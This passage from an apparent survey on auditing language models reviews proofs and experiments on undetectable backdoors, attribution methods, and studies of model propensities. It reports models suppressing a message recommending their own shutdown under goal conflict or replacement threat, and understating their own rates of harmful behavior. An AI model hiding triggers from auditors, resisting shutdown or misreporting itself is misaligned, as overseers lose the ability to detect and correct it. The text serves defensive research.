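Most successful methods exploit side effects of how researchers plant test backdoors, and a careful attacker can reduce those side effects. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the weight statistic can train a model so that the trigger no longer ranks first overall, although it still ranked first in some part of every such model. Backdoors from pretraining may also leave fewer signs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers acquired during pretraining largely use the same attention components as ordinary French and German, so a scanner that looks for abnormal processing might find little. For some backdoors, researchers have proved that no efficient test can find them.

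A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence if the model could have a kind of backdoor that the scanner misses. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, and that Microsoft's scanner would catch it 88 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3 percent. If the scanner always misses half of the plausible backdoors and catches 88 percent of the rest, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 6 percent.

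## Proven limits on finding backdoors

A search for a backdoor's trigger may fail only because the search method was too weak. For certain backdoors, though, researchers have proved that no efficient search can succeed if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

### A digital signature as the trigger

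*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one by running it. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish them even with access to the weights.

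The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme. Signing a message requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives its ordinary answer.

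The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an auditor could efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Almost all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

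If one string in 2¹²⁸ passes the signature check, an auditor who tries a billion strings per second will need about 10²² years to find one. A search that improves a trigger piece by piece does no better, because a nearly correct signature fails just as a random string does. Seeing triggers the attacker has already used doesn't help the auditor produce new ones either.

Even without cryptography, choosing queries cleverly does not help an auditor find triggers that follow no pattern. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers triggers scattered at random over a share ε of all inputs. Each new query has probability ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. With one trigger per billion inputs, a million queries have at most a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, however much computing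 power the auditor has. But triggers scattered like this are expected to be just as rare in real use. To make them rare in tests and common in deployment, an attacker needs secret information, such as a signing key.

Having the weights doesn't help an auditor find a trigger for the signature backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. The auditor may still be able to tell from the weights that a backdoor exists, because the construction doesn't hide the step that checks signatures.

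### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. One kind uses random Fourier features and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The vectors gᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged, but draws the random vectors from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classifier's answer. An auditor who could distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones could also solve lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other kind of network uses ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof for this network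 assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one fails after a single leak. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker altered it can get the key by subtracting one version from the other.

The networks are also much simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean network looks like. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a pretrained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks, and its backdoor withstood weight-based defenses in experiments, but the paper does not prove full white-box undetectability.

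Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. The backdoor gives the attacker no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even more strongly without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

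- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could let a forbidden image pass as a harmless one. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, no test can distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), even with unlimited computation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000-fold compression limits the advantage to about 1 percent.

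The white-box results for language models require stronger cryptographic tools. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. As Bogdanov and colleagues note, this technique is far from practical, and in this setting even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary language models don't, so the theorem doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in their weights.

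### Transformer backdoors that resist elicitation

A backdoor can be impossible to activate without the key even if an auditor can detect it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes 2024 work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even an auditor with all the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates it.

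Password checks work on a similar principle. A website can store the output of a one-way function instead of the password, then apply the function to whatever a user types and compare the results. A thief who copies the stored value can see that the site checks passwords but can't work out what to type. For the same reason, access to weights and gradients may not help an auditor find a cryptographic trigger. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that make it misbehave, can't target the backdoor if nobody can find an input that triggers it.

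### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender receives a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from some class F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
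3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computation, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c · ε · VC(F))

where c stays between fixed constants. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If it is 1,000, the defender nearly always wins against a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, but has no such guarantee against one that affects one input in 1,000.

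Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to catch in a forward test. The defender already has the suspicious input, and in an inflexible class of functions, only an unusual one has exceptions for very few inputs. In the winning strategy, the defender trains new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 answers has about an 82 percent chance of containing none that the attacker altered. The defender then takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input and rejects it if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

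This strategy takes exponential time in general, but a polynomial-time version can defend F whenever F is efficiently learnable. F is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can use labeled examples to find a function that is probably close to the right one.

Defense can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs the answer at the leaf the input reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, one in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million gets that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender can check how deep the suspicious input goes. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because the defender examines how the function arrived at its answer.

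If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors across the class of all polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than by guessing, even with the trigger and a full description of the function. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defense can work for every possible network.

### What poisoned data can install

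Kaneko uses the link with learning to study backdoors that an attacker plants through the labels of poisoned training data. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs through ordinary training. A defender who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can rerun the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no attacker can install it this way.

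Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker had 10,000 examples of triggers. Under one rule, an input was a trigger if the number at a secret position was large. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the backdoor on new inputs | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
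|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models with the harder rule classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an auditor with an inverse query lacks. A secret password is easy to learn from one example but may be infeasible to guess without any. In another experiment, Kaneko got the examples by running a trigger search on the backdoored model, using its known reply. This worked well when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to be present. With ten strings, most runs didn't reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

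### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the results. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. The program never has to add x and y directly, so an error planted at that input has no effect.

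For a model that predicts a roughly linear quantity, the defender picks random points on lines through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's outputs there. The defender then uses the median of many such estimates instead of the model's output on the suspicious input. An attacker can't corrupt the outputs at many of the random points without lowering the model's average accuracy, which the defender can measure. But to guarantee an error below δ on every input with n variables, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 variables, the model must be 2,000 times more precise than the guarantee.

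Similar methods work if the true answers are close to a polynomial or to certain simple Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. The proofs hold no matter how the attacker built the backdoor, and even if the attacker chooses the input, whereas the input in Christiano and colleagues' game is chosen at random. But the true answers must have a known kind of structure, and the defender must know how inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended prompts have such a structure, so these methods don't yet apply to chatbots.

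More training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent doesn't change it, while keeping its outputs identical and its size similar. They also showed that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input removes backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes.

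### How far the theorems reach

The cryptographic theorems cover backdoors that an adversary designs deliberately. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something other than poisoned labels, such as direct control of the weights or of the random numbers used in training. The failure to learn the 16-position rule also suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic trigger by accident. An accidental trigger can still be hard to find, but these proofs give no reason to think finding it is impossible.

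An attacker who uses ordinary training can still make a backdoor harder to find. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites one method that keeps inputs that nearly match the trigger from setting off the backdoor, and another that hinders gradient-based search. Neither makes the planted trigger much less effective.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They say the analogy fails because their attacker has to work with a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive model's trigger would arise from its architecture and training data. For that reason, a defense that retrains on the model's answers might reproduce the deception. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation in their formal sense, but could well produce a model that is hard to understand.

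Some hardness results need no cryptographic assumption. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger, built from a finite set of values, that works for all inputs in a given set. Certifying that a network resists small input changes also means checking a condition for all inputs in a set, but it doesn't involve searching for a trigger. Wurm proves that the trigger problem is harder: a manageable number of such certifications can't settle it unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case result, so the problem may still be easy for a particular network.

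Proofs that nobody can efficiently find a trigger also do not rule out detecting a backdoor by inspecting the weights. The signature check is visible in the weights, and Khilar's statistic found part of the trigger in ordinary backdoored models without running them. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can now write backdoors directly into weights, so the model has no poisoned training text to leak, and that a weight scan flagged 91.4 percent of such models at a false-positive rate of 9.7 percent. If one model in a collection of 1,000 had such a backdoor, that scan would flag about 97 clean models.

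A developer auditing its own model can also examine the training process, which Christiano and colleagues note might reveal a trigger despite obfuscation. In their unbeatable construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily identify the trigger.

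## Tracing a behavior to the parts of the input that caused it

An auditor sometimes already has an input that makes a model misbehave, such as an incident transcript or one of the WeirdChat prompts, and wants to know which parts of it matter. Input attribution scores each part by how much it helped cause the output. This is a local inverse query because the auditor searches the parts of one prompt rather than all possible prompts.

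### Four ways to score the parts of a prompt

Suppose a prompt has n parts, such as sentences. Let N be the full set of parts, and let f(S) be the probability that the model shows the behavior when the prompt contains only the parts in S. The simplest method deletes one part at a time and records how far the probability falls:

dⱼ = f(N) − f(N without j)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt in random order. The Shapley value of part j is the average change in f when j arrives:

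φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with j) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. Calculating it exactly requires computing f for all 2ⁿ sets, or about 3 × 10²⁹ sets for a prompt of 98 sentences, so auditors estimate the sum from a sample of sets.

Integrated gradients needs white-box access. It treats the input as a list of numbers x, such as token embeddings, and compares it with a neutral baseline x′, often all zeros. It then adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

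IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f has to be something the auditor can differentiate, such as the probability of the exact response the model gave.

The last method fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the results of many random deletions. In *ContextCite* (2024), the procedure removes a random selection of parts, computes the probability p of the original response, and repeats this with new selections. It then fits

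ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ w₀ + Σ wⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is 1 if part j was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wⱼ is the score of part j. The left side is the log-odds, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) recommends because it can take any value, as a linear formula can, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fit uses Lasso, which adds a penalty λ Σ |wⱼ| that pushes most weights to zero. This suits language models because a given statement often depends on only a few parts of the prompt. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Running the deletions on a smaller model is cheaper still, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the resulting scores match the original model's less well.

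A score for one exact response can miss the same behavior expressed in different words. To score the behavior itself, the auditor has to sample many responses to each shortened prompt and judge whether each one shows the behavior. If the behavior appears about 70 percent of the time, estimating its probability to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 samples per prompt.

### When two parts work together

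Suppose a support assistant, while helping a user with an invoice, says it went on a hike at the weekend. Besides the request about the invoice, the prompt has four parts that an auditor can remove: a name ("You are Maya from the support team"), the user's question about Maya's weekend, an instruction to be chatty, and the date. With the full prompt, the model claims a human experience 70 percent of the time. The name and the question together add 60 percentage points, but neither adds anything without the other. The instruction to be chatty adds 10 points regardless of which other parts are present, and the date has no effect.

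Deleting one part at a time gives scores of 0.6 for the name, 0.6 for the question, 0.1 for the chatty instruction and 0 for the date. These add up to 1.3, although the probability they are supposed to explain is only 0.7. A prompt with the name but without the question produces the behavior no more often than a prompt with neither, so an auditor who reads the scores as separate contributions would wrongly expect the name to produce the behavior in any conversation.

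The Shapley values add up to 0.7. The name adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it arrives after the question and nothing in the other half, so its value is the average, 0.3. The question also gets 0.3, the chatty instruction 0.1 and the date 0. A linear surrogate fitted to the probabilities of all 16 combinations has the same weights, but it predicts 25 percent for the prompt without the question, when the true probability is 10 percent.

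These Shapley values don't reveal that the model needs both parts. Two other models, one in which the effects simply add up and one in which either part is enough, would have exactly the same values:

| | Both parts needed | Effects add up | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Name removed | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Name and question removed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
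| Deletion score of the name | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the name | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If either part alone is enough to cause the behavior, deleting one at a time suggests that neither matters. The auditor can tell the three models apart by removing each part separately and then both together. With four parts, testing all 16 combinations at 320 samples each takes about 5,000 runs. For a long prompt, the auditor could use a surrogate to pick a few promising parts and then test combinations of those.

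Deletion can also leave text unlike anything the model has seen, so the output may change just because the prompt reads oddly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this by training Steerling-8B with random tokens masked out. The model learns a representation of "no information at this position", which an auditor can substitute for deleted text. Most language models have no such representation, so an auditor should try replacing a sentence with a harmless one as well as deleting it.

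### What the scores can't tell an auditor

The ambiguity in the table is an instance of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

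An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most common method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's output rises or stays flat as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The auditor may use any decision rule that looks only at the scores. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across all models whose output rises, and its specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models whose output stays flat. The theorem states that

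specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin would distinguish models that have the rise from flat models equally well. If a rule has at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the rise in every model that has one, then it raises a false alarm at least 90 percent of the time for some flat model. The same holds for any other pair of behaviors the auditor might want to distinguish.

A model with a single feature shows why. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose f(1) is 0.7. A model that is flat around 1 but falls to 0.1 at the baseline gets a score of 0.6, even though small changes to the input don't affect its output. Another model drops steeply just below 1 and climbs back to 0.7 at the baseline, so it gets a score of 0 despite being sensitive to small changes. The general proof uses the same approach, keeping the model fixed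 near the input and changing it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value.

The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent versions, as ordinary neural networks are.

It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and for a small enough change the plain gradient gives the right answer. It also doesn't directly cover features with only two values, such as whether a sentence is present or absent, but the table above shows that Shapley values can mislead there too.

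The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

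An auditor can check which parts of an input affect a behavior by running the model on changed inputs and comparing the outputs. This can take many runs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would, by one calculation, detect sensitivity to a feature more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. Attribution scores are therefore most useful to an auditor for deciding which forward queries to run.

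### A test with known rules

Attribution might still help if an auditor combines scores from several inputs. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model. Each copy answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields such as price or color. Its answers follow a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of those fields.

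As a control, the researchers also trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and a third to explain a false rule based on entirely different fields. The remaining third learned no explanations. Without this control, a tool that reads a model's internals might seem useful only because nobody had tried asking the model.

For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

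| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient of the answer for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

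Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but was slightly worse than having no extra information when they were false. The two attribution methods added about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false, while the other tools that read the model's internals did not reliably help.

Attribution helped much more with identifying which fields matter than with predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each proposed rule by F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of true fields that the rule names. When models gave no explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. For trees with four fields, it raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A rule also depends on thresholds and on how its conditions combine, which a list of important fields doesn't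 supply.

A plausible explanation for the differences between tools is that their scores depend to different degrees on whether a field belonged to the hidden rule. In the car scenario, this accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, 19 percent in the gradient's, and about 2 percent in those of the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into word predictions. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

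The advantage in accuracy is less impressive compared with one of the simpler baselines. A program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, without any access to the model's internals, predicted 77.1 percent of answers correctly when models gave no explanations and 78.5 percent when they gave false ones. The program relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, making better use of the answers could achieve much of the gain from attribution.

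Real audits are harder than this test in most respects. The models had 2 billion parameters, every relevant fact had its own labeled field, and the hidden rules were short. But unlike a real auditor, the investigator couldn't choose which inputs to try. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator, testing 78 versions. The best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new kind of useful signal.

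### Internal features that detect a trigger without controlling the behavior

An auditor with white-box access can also trace a behavior from the input to features inside the model. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of claim about such features, using refusal as its example. The first is an association, where a feature predicts refusal. The second is the effect of an intervention, where changing the feature changes how often the model refuses. The third and strongest is the counterfactual claim that changing the feature would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

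For example, *LLM Forensics* examines models that switch to French or German on triggered prompts. The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on these prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then tested each candidate by setting it to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped (ablation), and by adding it on ordinary prompts to see whether the switch started (steering).

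In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention layer identified the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1. Yet steering with the candidate features from that layer produced French in at most 1 percent of outputs, and ablating them didn't reduce switching to French at all. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, had much larger effects. Ablating a set of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent, and steering with one of them made the model write French on 89 percent of ordinary prompts.

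Stopping a behavior and starting it can also depend on different features. Ablation at the same layer reduced German on triggered prompts from 92 percent to zero, but steering with the German features had no effect on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest steering failed because the model had seen little German in training.

Attribution scores were misleading in the model's last layer. Gradient attribution marked the leading French features there as drivers of the switch, but steering with them produced French at most 3 percent of the time. When they were ablated, the rate of French on triggered prompts was slightly higher, at 77 percent instead of 71. Apparently, earlier layers had already determined the output language, and these features reflected the result.

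A feature that only detects a trigger is still useful to an auditor, who can look for other prompts that activate it. To remove the behavior, a developer needs a feature that has passed the ablation test. All of these tests used a known trigger to select the features, so they don't show that the method would find an unknown trigger.

### From one prompt to a general condition

An auditor who can explain a behavior on one prompt still doesn't know when it occurs in general. The assistant that described a hike might do the same whenever it has a human name and someone asks about its life, or only in conversations about weekends. To find out, the auditor can vary one aspect of the situation at a time across many prompts and measure how the rate of the behavior changes.

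The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this on a large scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments, each with an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, meaning an action that goes against norms or the user's intentions. In one, an assistant decides which workplace messages the chief executive sees, and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times.

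Six of the factors are strategic, meaning they change what a goal-driven system would gain or lose by misbehaving. They include whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, and whether the model faces replacement. The other six, such as the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid misaligned actions, don't change those incentives.

The statistical model is a logistic regression. If p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, then

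ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here Fᵢ is the setting of factor i, cᵢ is the effect of that setting, and b is a separate constant for each combination of model and environment. The equation has the same form as the linear surrogate for a single prompt, but it describes a family of situations. The analysis is Bayesian, so each effect starts from a bell curve centered on zero, which the data shift and narrow.

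Järviniemi and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, where the odds of a behavior with probability p are p/(1 − p). According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 5 percent to about 7 percent, or a rate of 50 percent to 60 percent. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions and instructions about acting independently also had large effects. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in a single model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92 percent of the time.

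The models' behavior depended little on whether the unsanctioned action could achieve anything. This is some evidence that they were not mainly pursuing consequences. But the prompts often spelled out goal conflicts over several paragraphs and mentioned only briefly whether an action would work, so the models may have overlooked that detail.

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues used a Shapley value, treating each group as one player. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the statistical fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 units when included first and 50 when included second, for an average of 55, so their share of the total is 55 percent. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30 and 70 percent. The share depends on which factors the researchers chose to include, so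 it doesn't measure how strategic a model is in any absolute sense.

The formula adds up the factors' effects, so it can't represent two factors that matter only together, like the name and the question in the example above. It would split their joint effect between them. The team tested a few such interactions, all involving whether the action could succeed, and none were statistically significant. In a sample of models and environments, even a version with extra factors explained only about half of the variation that the settings could account for.

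The way the researchers built the environments could also have distorted the results. Their first versions produced almost no unsanctioned behavior, so they revised them until it appeared. Suppose an auditor revises a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. Part of the drop would occur whatever the auditor removed, because the revisions were tuned to the version with the threat. To limit this bias, the researchers tried each revision on randomly chosen settings and models. That makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the overall rates still don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

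One environment strongly influenced the results for goal conflict. In it, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable. After the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of a stated goal and a goal conflict were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

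UK AISI takes the results as evidence that earlier examples of misbehavior partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says that its data don't directly test such explanations. That caution seems right, since a model may respond to a goal conflict because it is pursuing its goal, because the conflict draws attention to the chance to interfere, or because it is unsure what the user wants.

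*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a member of the AISI team, proposes judging such explanations by how well they predict a model's behavior in environments not used to form them. For example, an auditor who thinks that a human name and a personal question make an assistant invent a life story could write new prompts with both, only one, or neither, predict how often the assistant will invent one in each case, and then run the model.

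## Asking the model about itself, or reading its activations

An auditor can ask a model what it would do in a described situation, or which inputs would make it misbehave. The auditor might then be able to avoid running the model in that situation or searching for a trigger. An auditor who doesn't trust the model's answers can put the same questions to a second model that reads the first model's activations. An answer takes only one run, so even a moderately reliable method would save a lot of work.

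### Predicting its own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the forward form on 12 models and nine behavioral evaluations. They split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the behavior occurred in each. In a test of flattery, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They correlated these rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the predictions don't show which conditions are worse.

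| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
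| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models' answers about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

An auditor with test results for several other models would therefore do better to average them than to ask the new model about itself. This is partly because models behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add little. On two tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the variation was specific to the model, yet self-predictions from the test questions still reached only 0.11 and 0.22. Those two results are less conclusive because the models saw only the start of a long task.

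The answers were also biased in the models' favor. For harmful behaviors, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below their estimate for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, direct self-reports were 42 points too low on average. An auditor who has to rely on a model's answers should therefore ask about AI agents in general rather than about the model itself.

*Me, Myself, and π* reports more favorable results. In one task, models had to predict a specified word, from the first to the tenth, in the reply they would give to a prompt. Models couldn't write out their reasoning, so they couldn't draft the reply first. Ten models scored between 38 and 60 percent. Across all the benchmark's tasks, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02).

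The two studies measure different kinds of self-prediction. A model predicting its reply to a given prompt has already begun the computation that produces that reply. Predicting whether it gives in more often on chemistry than on law requires information about its behavior across many conversations that aren't in its context. Auditors mostly need the second kind of prediction, since they can get a single reply by running the model.

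### Naming the input behind an output

*Me, Myself, and π* defines inverse policy introspection as finding

arg max over z of π(τ | z, s)

Here τ is an output, s is the visible context, z is a hidden input such as a secret prompt, and π is the model's probability of producing τ. The answer is the z that makes τ most likely. The formula has no prior p(z), so a bizarre input can score higher than a plausible one, as happened in the search for "Sebastian Vettel".

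The benchmark avoids this problem by supplying a list of candidates. The model sees a response and five questions, the original and four paraphrases, and must pick the one that produced the response. Random guessing would score 20 percent. The ten models scored between 36 and 61 percent, with Grok 4.1 Fast the highest. The advantage of predicting oneself may not extend to this task, because the pooled score for self-introspection was 39 percent, lower than the scores of eight of the ten models.

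In a second inverse task, a model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word. Every model scored above 90 percent, so the task hardly distinguishes between them.

Both tasks are much easier than an audit. The list in the first task always contains the right answer, and the clues in the second are meant to reveal the word. An auditor looking for a backdoor has no such list, and the misbehavior may contain no clue to its trigger.

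### Training a model to name its trigger

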